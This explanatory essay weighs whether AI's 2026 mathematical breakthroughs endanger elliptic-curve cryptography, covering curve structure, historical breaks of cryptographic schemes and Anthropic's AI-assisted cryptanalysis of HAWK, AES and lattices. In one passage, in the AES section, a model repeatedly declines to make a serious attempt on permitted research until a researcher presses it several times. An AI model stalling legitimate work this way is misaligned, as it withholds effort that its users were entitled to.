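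### Results before and after the warning

The same model had become known in September for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The model constructed a counterexample in which the equations produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The counterexample did not give engineers a faster way to calculate a flow.

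After Drake's post, AI kept advancing at a pace that startled even people who had expected a lot, including Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. On 8 November he announced that AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result rules out quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about very long strings of random bits. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which relies on a kind of structure that random bits lack.

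Twelve days later the Riemann hypothesis itself fell. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove a generalised version of it, and the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that at dinner the night before someone had asked him whether this was still several years away. The October result, which had seemed extraordinary, was out of date after 45 days. (The 新浪网 summary of Drake's interview treats the hypothesis as part of OpenAI's October release, but that release contained only the 7/8 result.)

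On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI published separate proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that some of the permanent's plus signs are minus signs in the determinant. The determinant has a short recipe of additions and multiplications. With the new proofs, AI again showed that a problem is hard, because any such recipe for the permanent must grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the table. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that theorists have regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

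A result from the next day complicates Drake's point about fallen beliefs. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, others lowered it further, and OpenAI's October release brought it down to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can beat 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. They were wrong because the problem is harder than they thought. Experts can therefore underestimate a problem's difficulty as well as overestimate it, and when AI overturns their beliefs, the problem may turn out to be harder.

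The closest analogue to a break came on the same day, when OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, reported the release in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as a factory's profit, within limits that are simple sums, such as the hours and materials available. Provably efficient methods have existed since 1979, but their guaranteed maximum number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had. The new algorithm's maximum depends only on the number of variables and limits. Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in her field.

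Generations of specialists had failed to find an algorithm that existed, and Drake fears they have also missed one that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. But computers already solved large linear programs routinely, so the discovery improved the guarantee for a task that was already feasible. An attack on secp256k1 would have to make a computation feasible that would now take a billion fast machines billions of years.

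### "Mathematical superintelligence"

None of the accounts of Drake's post quotes a definition of "mathematical superintelligence". The phrase could mean a system that is better than the best mathematicians at every part of their work or, more loosely, one that solves hard problems faster and more cheaply than the whole profession.

Drake has a strong case by the looser standard. No person or group has ever settled so many open problems, in so many fields, in six weeks. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who achieved the zeta result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to TechSpot. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson called the day of the release "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". In September he had written in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even his most sceptical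 colleagues would have accepted AI solving the Clay problems as a sign that it was time to panic. More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, and Signal Desk reports that they used words including "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented".

The demanding standard is harder to meet. The model failed on nine problems out of ten, at least with the effort OpenAI allowed it. Its successes also vary in originality. Leech and colleagues found little new in the zeta paper. It includes a new sieve (a technique for counting primes) but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. The number theorist Frank Calegari still called the result "a very strong intermediate result", and said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI also said this proof had not come from its standard procedure, so it probably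 took far more than three hours of computing.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards the Unique Games conjecture for as long as he had known her. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from another AI model, and many of its citations were irrelevant. Aaronson thought that, at that point, humans understood hardly any of the proofs in the release. Poor explanation is a weakness in a mathematician, but it would matter much less in an attack on ECDSA, because anyone could test the attack by running it on a public key and checking whether it produced the right private key.

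Moshkovitz's reading also supports Drake's argument better than the success rate does. A construction that surprised a specialist after many years of work on the problem suggests that AI can sometimes go beyond known methods. If AI could only combine those methods, cryptographers could take some comfort from having already tried them on elliptic curves.

Even so, nobody can estimate the chance of a break from the number of solved problems. OpenAI counted a problem as solved whether the model proved or disproved the statement, and Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 as counterexamples. But a break of ECDSA requires one particular answer, that a practical attack exists.

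More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An independent advisory group that OpenAI had helped to assemble, whose members included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, then asked AI developers "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models," according to TechSpot. The group objected to discoveries by systems that outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI took the group's advice on how to publish but continued testing, saying that evaluating its internal models would help it develop tools for science.

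This dispute does not count against Drake's claim, since people seldom call for a halt to something that doesn't work. It does matter for his warning, because if the companies had agreed to stop, the public would have had fewer signs of what the models could do. Independent cryptographers also can't test the best models on elliptic curves, because the companies keep those models to themselves.

### No papers on cryptography

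The catalogue gives some support to Drake's remark in December that none of the 722 papers concerned cryptography. Cryptography is usually classed as a branch of theoretical computer science, and none of the 40 groups under that heading has a title about encryption, signatures or the discrete logarithm problem. Whether the total is exactly zero depends on whether one counts a group under quantum computing titled "Exact quantum factoring over a fixed finite gate set". The RSA cryptosystem relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but quantum computers could already factor them in theory, and the title suggests a refinement of that theory.

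The absence of cryptography results is probably not a coincidence. If 1% of the 4,000 problems had been about cryptography and the model had solved them at its usual rate of 9%, it would have solved three or four on average, with about a 2% chance of solving none. The 1% is invented, but Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), published a month before the release, lists lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already produced new results. So someone at OpenAI probably decided either not to give the model cryptography problems or not to publish its solutions.

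The reported ban on ordinary staff asking OpenAI's unreleased models about cryptography has less support. It rests on Drake's account in the 新浪网 summary, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any such rule. In the same summary, Drake describes AI companies in general as cautious and says they also block ordinary users' prompts about cryptography. A rule for staff would be consistent with that, and a company might well adopt one simply to avoid helping criminals. It would also leave room for a few authorised employees to ask such questions, and Drake has been pressing the companies to set up dedicated cryptography teams.

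If such a rule already applied before October and explains the gap, the release isn't reassuring, because it contains no failed attempts on ECDSA. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI never posed cryptographic problems or held back the answers, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the 4,000 problems included any.

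## Why might elliptic curves be easier to break than hash functions?

Outsiders can't see how well the best AI models attack ECDSA, so much of Drake's argument depends on his contrast between elliptic curves and hash functions. A curve has structure, meaning regularities that let someone learn facts about many points without a separate calculation for each.

A signature scheme needs structure. In the toy example, the checker combined 3 copies of G with 11 copies of the public key, which works only because adding points follows the same rules as adding numbers. A hash function doesn't need any relation between the hashes of different messages, so its designer can scramble the data as thoroughly as possible.

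### Schoof, Frobenius and pairings

The number of points on a curve over a prime p differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. For the toy curve, p + 1 is 18 and there are 19 points, so the difference is 18 − 19 = −1. For a 256-bit curve, this bound leaves about 2¹³⁰ possible totals, and there are far too many points to count one by one. In 1985 René Schoof published an algorithm that finds the exact total quickly. It calculates the remainders when the difference is divided by 2, 3, 5 and so on. For the toy curve these remainders are 1, 2 and 4, and −1 is the only whole number between −8 and 8 that fits all three. For secp256k1, the 27 primes up to 103 are enough to determine the difference.

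Schoof's algorithm gets these remainders from the Frobenius map, which raises both coordinates of a point to the power p. This leaves ordinary points unchanged. On the toy curve, where p is 17, a coordinate of 5 becomes 5¹⁷, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 17. But a curve also has points with coordinates in larger number systems, much as x² = −1 has solutions once imaginary numbers are allowed. The map moves those points, but it follows a fixed rule. On the toy curve, if you apply the map twice to any point, add the result of applying it once, and then add 17 copies of the original point, you always get zero. Since the map leaves ordinary points unchanged, the sum for them is 1 + 1 + 17 = 19 copies of the same point, and 19 is the number of ordinary points on the curve.

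Neither discovery reveals a private key, and designers use Schoof's algorithm to find curves with a suitable number of points. But both show that a short calculation can establish an exact fact about a curve with roughly 2²⁵⁶ points.

A pairing takes two points and returns an element of a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, multiply and divide. Pairing the sum of *a* copies of P with the sum of *b* copies of Q gives the same result as pairing P with Q and raising the output to the power *ab*. This lets someone check a product of two secret numbers without knowing either, which adding points alone does not allow.

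Pairings exist on every curve of this kind, but most are impractical because their outputs are too big. The outputs lie in a field with pᵏ elements, where k is the smallest positive whole number for which pᵏ leaves remainder 1 when divided by the number of points on the curve. For the toy curve, which has 19 points, k is 9, so the field has about 119 billion elements. For secp256k1, k is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, so no computer could store even one output.

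### Four curves

Drake thinks some curves are more at risk than others. According to the 新浪网 summary of his December interview, blockchain developers had made bolder choices than the rest of the internet, and he said their curves might be broken first. He compared four curves, and the public estimates for them are roughly as follows.

| Curve | Main use | Extra structure | Bits of security |
|---|---|---|---|
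| P-256 | Websites and other internet traffic | None known | 128 |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets | A shortcut for multiplying points | 127 |
| BLS12-381 | Ethereum's validators | A usable pairing | 120 |
| BN254 | Many proof systems on Ethereum | A usable pairing | 100 to 110 |

P-256 has the least structure of the four, because its designers derived one of its coefficients from a hash. People distrusted it because the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the input to that hash, called the seed, without explaining where it came from. In October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator started with the time of day. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with his own program. He also found about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and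 he can't explain why it skipped the others. Someone looking for a rare type of weak curve would normally have to reject far more than half of the candidates, so the finding makes it less likely that the NSA deliberately chose a weak curve, but it isn't evidence against weaknesses that nobody knew of.

The shortcut in secp256k1 comes from its equation, y² = x³ + 7. Multiplying x by a number whose cube is 1 leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the new x and the old y give another point on the curve. Replacing the real prime with 13 gives a miniature version with seven points, including the one at infinity. Here 3 is such a number, because its cube, 27, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13. Tripling the x-coordinate of the point G = (7, 5) modulo 13 gives (8, 5), which is 2G. Tripling it again gives (11, 5), which is 4G.

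On the real curve, one multiplication of the x-coordinate replaces several hundred point additions. Mathematicians call such a map an endomorphism, and this type is known as GLV after Robert Gallant, Robert Lambert and Scott Vanstone, who showed in 2001 how to use it. Wallet software can use it to check signatures faster, by replacing one multiplication by a 256-bit number with two simultaneous multiplications by 128-bit numbers.

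EconoTimes reports that Drake worries this shortcut also increases exposure. The map is known to speed up the standard attack by only a factor of √3, which is less than one bit. ecdlp.live's *Hall of Fame*, part of a public contest to break small curves, lists a 144-bit curve of this type at about 2⁷¹ steps instead of 2⁷². Researchers have known about the map for 25 years and have published no larger speedup from it.

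Pairings have reduced security more. The designers of BLS12-381 and BN254 chose curves on which k is only 12, so that software could compute the pairing. Ethereum uses BLS12-381 to merge thousands of validators' signatures into one, and developers use BN254 for SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone did a long calculation correctly. But a usable pairing also lets an attacker target the finite field. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster method for attacking fields of this kind, and specialists lowered their estimates of BN254's security from 128 bits to between 100 and 110. BLS12-381 lost less because its prime is longer. BN254 is therefore already close to 100 bits, a level Drake considers still out of any state's reach.

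### When structure was fatal

Several schemes that experts trusted have failed because of their structure. In the early 1990s Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone showed that a pairing can turn the discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve into the corresponding problem in a finite field, where better methods exist. This doesn't help on most curves, because the finite field is too large. But cryptographers had been considering supersingular curves, a convenient family for which the field's elements are at most six times as long as the curve's coordinates. The ecdlp.live contest includes a 128-bit supersingular curve. The usual square-root attack on it would take 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack through the finite field takes about 2³⁴, a billion times fewer.

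In the late 1990s, several mathematicians independently found a worse weakness in curves with exactly p points, called anomalous curves. An outsider can compute the private key on such a curve about as quickly as the owner can sign, however long the key is.

The next failure affected finite fields of small characteristic, which are built from a small prime such as 2 and which designers liked because computers handle them efficiently. In 2013 and 2014 Antoine Joux and other researchers found attacks whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the key length. Specialists studied one pairing-friendly curve that relied on such a field and was rated at 128 bits of security, and they concluded that the new attacks did not affect it. Within months Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel refined the attacks and estimated the curve's security at about 59 bits.

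SIDH, a cryptographic scheme based on maps between elliptic curves called isogenies, went unbroken for eleven years. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, just after the American standards agency NIST had advanced a version of it, SIKE, to a further round of its post-quantum competition. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997 that had nothing to do with cryptography. This is the closest precedent for what Drake fears, because the necessary mathematics had been in print for 25 years before anyone connected it to the scheme.

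However, each of the four breaks depended on a special weakness. The curve had a small k or exactly p points, the field was built from a small prime, or, in SIDH, users had to publish extra points that revealed too much. None of these weaknesses applies to secp256k1. Its number of points is about 4 × 10³⁸ less than p, and software can check for the known weaknesses in moments.

Curves without these defects, over large prime fields, have withstood every published attack since the 1980s, though researchers have kept looking for better ones. Certicom, a company that sold elliptic-curve technology, set a series of public challenges in 1997, and ecdlp.live still lists the 131-bit one as unsolved. A 2015 survey by Galbraith and Gaudry described attempts to adapt finite-field methods to elliptic curves as an active area of research. Some attempts produced algorithms slower than the standard square-root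 attack. Delaplace and May's *Can we Beat the Square Root Bound for ECDLP over 𝔽p2* (2020) gives an algorithm that takes about p^1.314 steps on curves with about p² points, where the standard attack takes about p. At 256 bits, that is 2¹⁶⁸ steps instead of 2¹²⁸.

However, "well-chosen" curves have a good record partly by definition, because cryptographers stopped counting a family of curves as well chosen once it was broken. In 1990, for example, a supersingular curve could have counted as well chosen. The record shows that the known weaknesses are easy to avoid, but it is weaker evidence that there are no others.

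### What Shoup proved

In 1997, Victor Shoup proved the square-root limit on attacks that only add and compare points. His proof models an attacker who sees meaningless labels instead of coordinates. If the number of points, n, is prime, this attacker has at most about an m²/n chance of finding the private key after m operations. On secp256k1, 2¹⁰⁰ operations would give at most about a one in 70 quadrillion chance.

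No future AI can get around this theorem, but a real attacker can read the coordinates. Arithmetic with remainders shows how much difference that makes. If the numbers 0 to 18 are added modulo 19 and G is 5, the private key 7 gives the public key 7 × 5 = 35, which reduces to 16. This system has the same pattern of additions as the toy curve with 19 points, so Shoup's limit applies to both. Yet anyone who can see the numbers can recover the private key, 7, by dividing 16 by 5 modulo 19.

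The security of an elliptic curve therefore depends on its points behaving like meaningless labels, even though they aren't. Anomalous curves are insecure because mathematicians found a quick way to translate their points into ordinary numbers, where division solves the problem. Shoup's theorem holds for those curves too, but it doesn't rule out this kind of attack.

For a long time, the best general attacks on prime-field curves used no structure beyond a few symmetries. That changed, at least in theory, three weeks after Drake's warning. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the worst-case work of solving a 3SAT puzzle grows by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. According to kjfriedo's Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum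 then used the new technique to design an algorithm for elliptic curves. Its running time on a b-bit curve is 2^(c·b/(log b)^(1/4)) for some constant c, which is faster than the square-root method for long enough keys.

The algorithm is faster only for long enough keys, and the length required depends on an unknown constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the algorithm needs about 2¹⁵² steps at 256 bits, more than the old attack, and becomes faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits. The real constant could be better or worse, but nobody has published one for P-256. The underlying 3SAT result has the same limitation. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes it as a statement about growth at infinite size, "not about counting any actual puzzle faster". Computer scientists call a method like this a galactic algorithm, because it beats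 its rivals only on inputs far larger than any in use.

Satoru Kanno (菅野), chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect, checked a related algorithm from Zhejiang University step by step. His article *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* reports that a single stage of the algorithm would take far more work on P-256 than the entire standard attack. He sees no reason in the Zhejiang paper to change the curve's 128-bit security estimate, but he doesn't rule out that another way of doing the counting could be faster.

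These papers help Drake's argument even though they have no practical use. Until October, forty years of work on elliptic curves had produced no general method of attack faster than square-root time, even in theory. Defenders of elliptic curves can no longer cite the lack of such a method, and the idea behind the new result came from AI working on a different problem.

### Would RSA fall first?

In December, Drake ranked RSA as the easiest target, discrete logarithms in finite fields second and elliptic curves last, which fits what mathematicians have achieved so far. Whole numbers split into smaller factors, as 12 splits into 2 × 2 × 3, and the best attacks on RSA and finite fields collect many numbers with only small factors and combine them. Points on a curve don't split into smaller points in any comparable way, and *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*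 (2026) notes that no general analogue of this method is known for elliptic curves. Elliptic curves can therefore use shorter keys. According to *Elliptic Curve Cryptography in Practice (SageMath)*, a 256-bit curve is about as secure as RSA with 3,072-bit numbers.

But RSA's longer keys already make up for the known attacks on it, so the ranking also assumes that problems that have become easier to attack will become easier still. They may, since past progress suggests there is something to exploit. On the other hand, mathematicians have studied factoring for centuries but elliptic-curve cryptography for only four decades, so more of the easy discoveries about curves may remain to be made.

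The few public details of the NSA's 2 December announcement suggest the opposite order. The agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for schemes that use pairings. It accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary fallback. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reports a rumour that a new algorithm cuts the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. That would leave 256-bit curves with about 85 bits of security and would not affect RSA.

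Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, traces the preference to 2015, when the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and brought RSA back. He suspects that it already knew of a weakness then, which would explain the odd decision but is speculation. Not everyone who was briefed exempts RSA. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, telling people to assume that the warning covers anything using "RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

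Hurst's objection is a good one, because a list that would look the same either way is weak evidence. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) also points out that no public paper explains what is wrong with P-256 or whether other curves share the problem. If Valsorda is right, Drake was right to worry about elliptic curves but wrong about the order in which they would break. A weakness in P-256 would also undercut his view that the main danger is the extra structure in blockchain curves, which P-256 lacks.

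### How much margin do hash functions have?

A hash function scrambles its input in a series of similar rounds. Cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The safety margin is how many more rounds the full function has than the longest version they have broken so far. In most of these attacks, they look for a collision, which is two different inputs with the same output.

Drake reportedly said in December that attackers had got through only 5 of the 24 rounds of Keccak, the hash function Ethereum uses. That fairly describes the collisions people have actually produced. A 2022 paper described an attack on six rounds of one variant, but it would take about 2¹²⁴ steps and still leave three quarters of the rounds unbroken.

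Drake said that AI had found collisions for a "variant" of SHA-256, Bitcoin's main hash function, with 39 of the 64 rounds in an open contest called HashMash. Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and Gaoli Wang published a 39-round collision in 2024, but it was of an easier kind, in which the attacker may choose the internal starting values that the real function fixes. The practical record for ordinary collisions that year was 31 rounds. The word "variant" suggests that the AI result is also of the easier kind, in which case it matches what people had done two years earlier.

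To get past the hash that protects a fresh address, an attacker has to find an input that produces one particular output, which is normally much harder than finding a collision. With the old hash function MD5, for example, a laptop can find collisions in seconds, but the best published method for matching a chosen output takes about 2¹²³ steps.

Drake's claim that hash functions weaken gradually fits some of the history. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that finding a collision in SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256, should take 2⁶⁹ steps instead of the expected 2⁸⁰. Nobody produced one until 2017, so users had twelve years of warning. MD5 users had less. Hans Dobbertin found a weakness in part of MD5 in 1996, and in 2004 Wang's team presented actual collisions for MD5 and three other hash functions. Rounds don't all add the same amount of difficulty, and a new idea can let an attacker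 get past many of them at once.

Algebraic schemes don't always fail suddenly either. RSA has weakened over decades as factoring improved, and BN254 lost about 20 bits of security but remained infeasible to break. Still, all the instant failures described above were algebraic, plausibly because algebraic problems have no rounds. A single translation into an easier problem can defeat the whole scheme, whereas an attack on a hash function usually has to follow a pattern through every round, and each round makes the pattern less likely to survive.

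Hash functions are also easier to repair than elliptic curves. Adding rounds to a hash function makes it slower but usually restores its security margin. A longer key helps an elliptic curve only if the attack still gets much harder as keys grow. Cook calculates that a 384-bit curve would again provide 128 bits of security under the rumoured N/3 attack, but no key length would be enough against an attack like the one on anomalous curves.

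No one has proved that hash functions are secure. A proof that they can't be reversed efficiently would also prove that P does not equal NP, which no one has done. Drake's point that people's failure to break a system is weak evidence that it is secure therefore applies to Keccak and SHA-256 too. Their lack of obvious structure is a good reason to trust them more than elliptic curves, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI won't find a way to break them.

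## What has AI found in cryptography itself?

AI models were finding bugs in cryptographic software before anyone showed that they could find flaws in the mathematics. On 28 July 2026, ten weeks before Drake's post, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found such flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main results, one against the proposed signature scheme HAWK and one against a shortened version of the cipher AES. Each cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models. Neither affected any system in use.

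### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST asked for more quantum-resistant signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when Mythos Preview found a faster attack. The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack. On HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic released code that runs the attack.

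The number of steps in the attack still grows exponentially with the key size, so larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. But the designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, and Anthropic thinks this would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work on NIST's other candidates or on lattice cryptography in general.

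The researcher who ran the experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. AI agents did the mathematics, and the researcher mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The idea concerned a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit such a symmetry if it could be found efficiently, but they hadn't determined whether it could.

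HAWK is a good example of what Drake fears, because it has a lot of structure and an AI model found a weakness in it that experts had missed. The same proportional cut in security would take secp256k1 from 128 bits to 76, and Drake thinks a state might manage an attack of that size. However, HAWK had been public for only a few years, and NIST runs its competitions partly to expose flaws in new designs. Cryptographers have been trying to break elliptic-curve schemes since 1985, so any remaining weakness is probably harder to find.

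### Ciphers with rounds removed

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a much tougher target. NIST adopted it in 2001, and few algorithms have had as much scrutiny. AES lets two parties who share a secret key scramble and unscramble their messages. It has no public key, and Bitcoin and Ethereum don't use it to authorise payments. Like a hash function, it works in rounds. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version, then made even larger improvements to attacks on two less prominent ciphers.

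| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Impractical; needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice | 200 to 800 times faster, but still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Fewer than 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

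The AES speedup amounts to eight to ten bits. Anthropic described the LEA and Serpent results as preliminary and had not yet published the details. It also reported less than tenfold improvements in attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon.

The LEA result complicates Drake's view that systems built from rounds weaken gradually. In one step, the attack on the shortened cipher went from being far from practical to taking an hour on a single computer. But the attack doesn't apply to the full cipher, whose eleven extra rounds kept users safe.

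The way the AES attack came about also supports one of Drake's points. At first the model made no serious attempt, repeatedly answering that AES was the most-studied cipher of its type and that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. It found the main idea three days after the switch to seven rounds and refined the attack over the next few days. Its initial reluctance apparently came from the experts' belief that the problem was hopeless. Such beliefs may discourage people too. If few cryptographers spend years on a problem they consider hopeless, decades without a break are weaker evidence of security than they seem.

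Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct, because nobody can run it. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, since the program either recovers the key or fails. A theoretical attack on ECDSA that saved only a few bits could also take experts a long time to check, and false alarms would be hard to dismiss.

Anthropic also worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a collection of ciphers that others can use to test language models. Anthropic says that only a year earlier, such models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

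### The origin of the official curves

On 16 October, nine days after Drake's post, Anthropic published Claude's finding that the seeds of P-256 and the other NIST curves came from a random-number generator started with the time of day in 1997 and 1998. Many people mistook the finding for an attack.

*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains why people were suspicious of the seeds. The NSA had put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, so cryptographers wondered whether it had done the same to the curves. The most popular innocent explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the exact words. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of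 Claude without mentioning this theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The team claimed a bounty that Valsorda had announced three years earlier and gave it to charity, which tripled it to $36,864.

This method left the NSA little room for sabotage. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, or roughly 2²⁶. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves each one produced, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options. Under the most detailed theory of how the agency might have planted a weak curve, it would have needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular rival whose designer had helped develop that theory.

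Anthropic's post was easy to misunderstand, partly because its headline, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, appeared while people were arguing about whether AI would break ECDSA. The seeds of the NIST curves are public constants, and Claude recovered only the method that produced them. But to someone who owns bitcoin, a "seed" is also the secret phrase from which a wallet derives its private keys, so a report that AI has recovered seeds sounds alarming. Stone quotes Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-host of the podcast *Moonshots*, who took the post as a sign that models "can probably achieve astonishing inversion attacks against crypto systems".

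Claude did work backwards from an output to an input, but a computer can quickly try 63 million starting times, whereas the standard attack on secp256k1 takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The curves would also be no weaker if everyone had always known the origin of the seeds. Anthropic had said in the post that the result was "not a cryptographic break, new attack, or weakness in the ECDSA curves". The result also had nothing to do with Bitcoin, because Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, isn't one of the NIST curves.

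### Structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices. Most attention went to an attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes cryptography more efficient. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support ML-KEM, while ML-DSA is less common.

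The attack, which would need a large quantum computer, solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. That is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. The degree, n, measures the size of each structured block in the lattice. The simplest quasi-polynomial formula is n raised to the power log₂ n. The table compares it with a polynomial, n³, and an exponential, 2ⁿ.

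| n | n³ | n to the power log₂ n | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹² | 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁶ |
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

The last two formulas give the same number at n = 16, but by n = 1,024 the exponential one is far larger. Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the quasi-polynomial figure by about 130,000 and the exponential one by 2²⁵⁶. A quasi-polynomial attack would therefore be a serious long-term problem for a designer who relied on increasing n to stay ahead of attackers.

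The table leaves out constants, which matter more than the formula at the sizes people use. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had seen the results two weeks in advance. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Both standards use n = 256, for which the simple formula gives 2⁶⁴, so the estimated exponent is more than 15 times larger. The older attacks on these standards are already impractical, and the new one would take vastly more computation.

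The standards also avoid the kind of growth that the attack exploits, because their designers kept n at 256 and increased security by using more blocks. The number of blocks is called the rank, and the computation Anthropic's attack requires rises very steeply with it. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson's view that the effect on real encryption "might strongly depend" on whether someone can reduce the influence of the rank.

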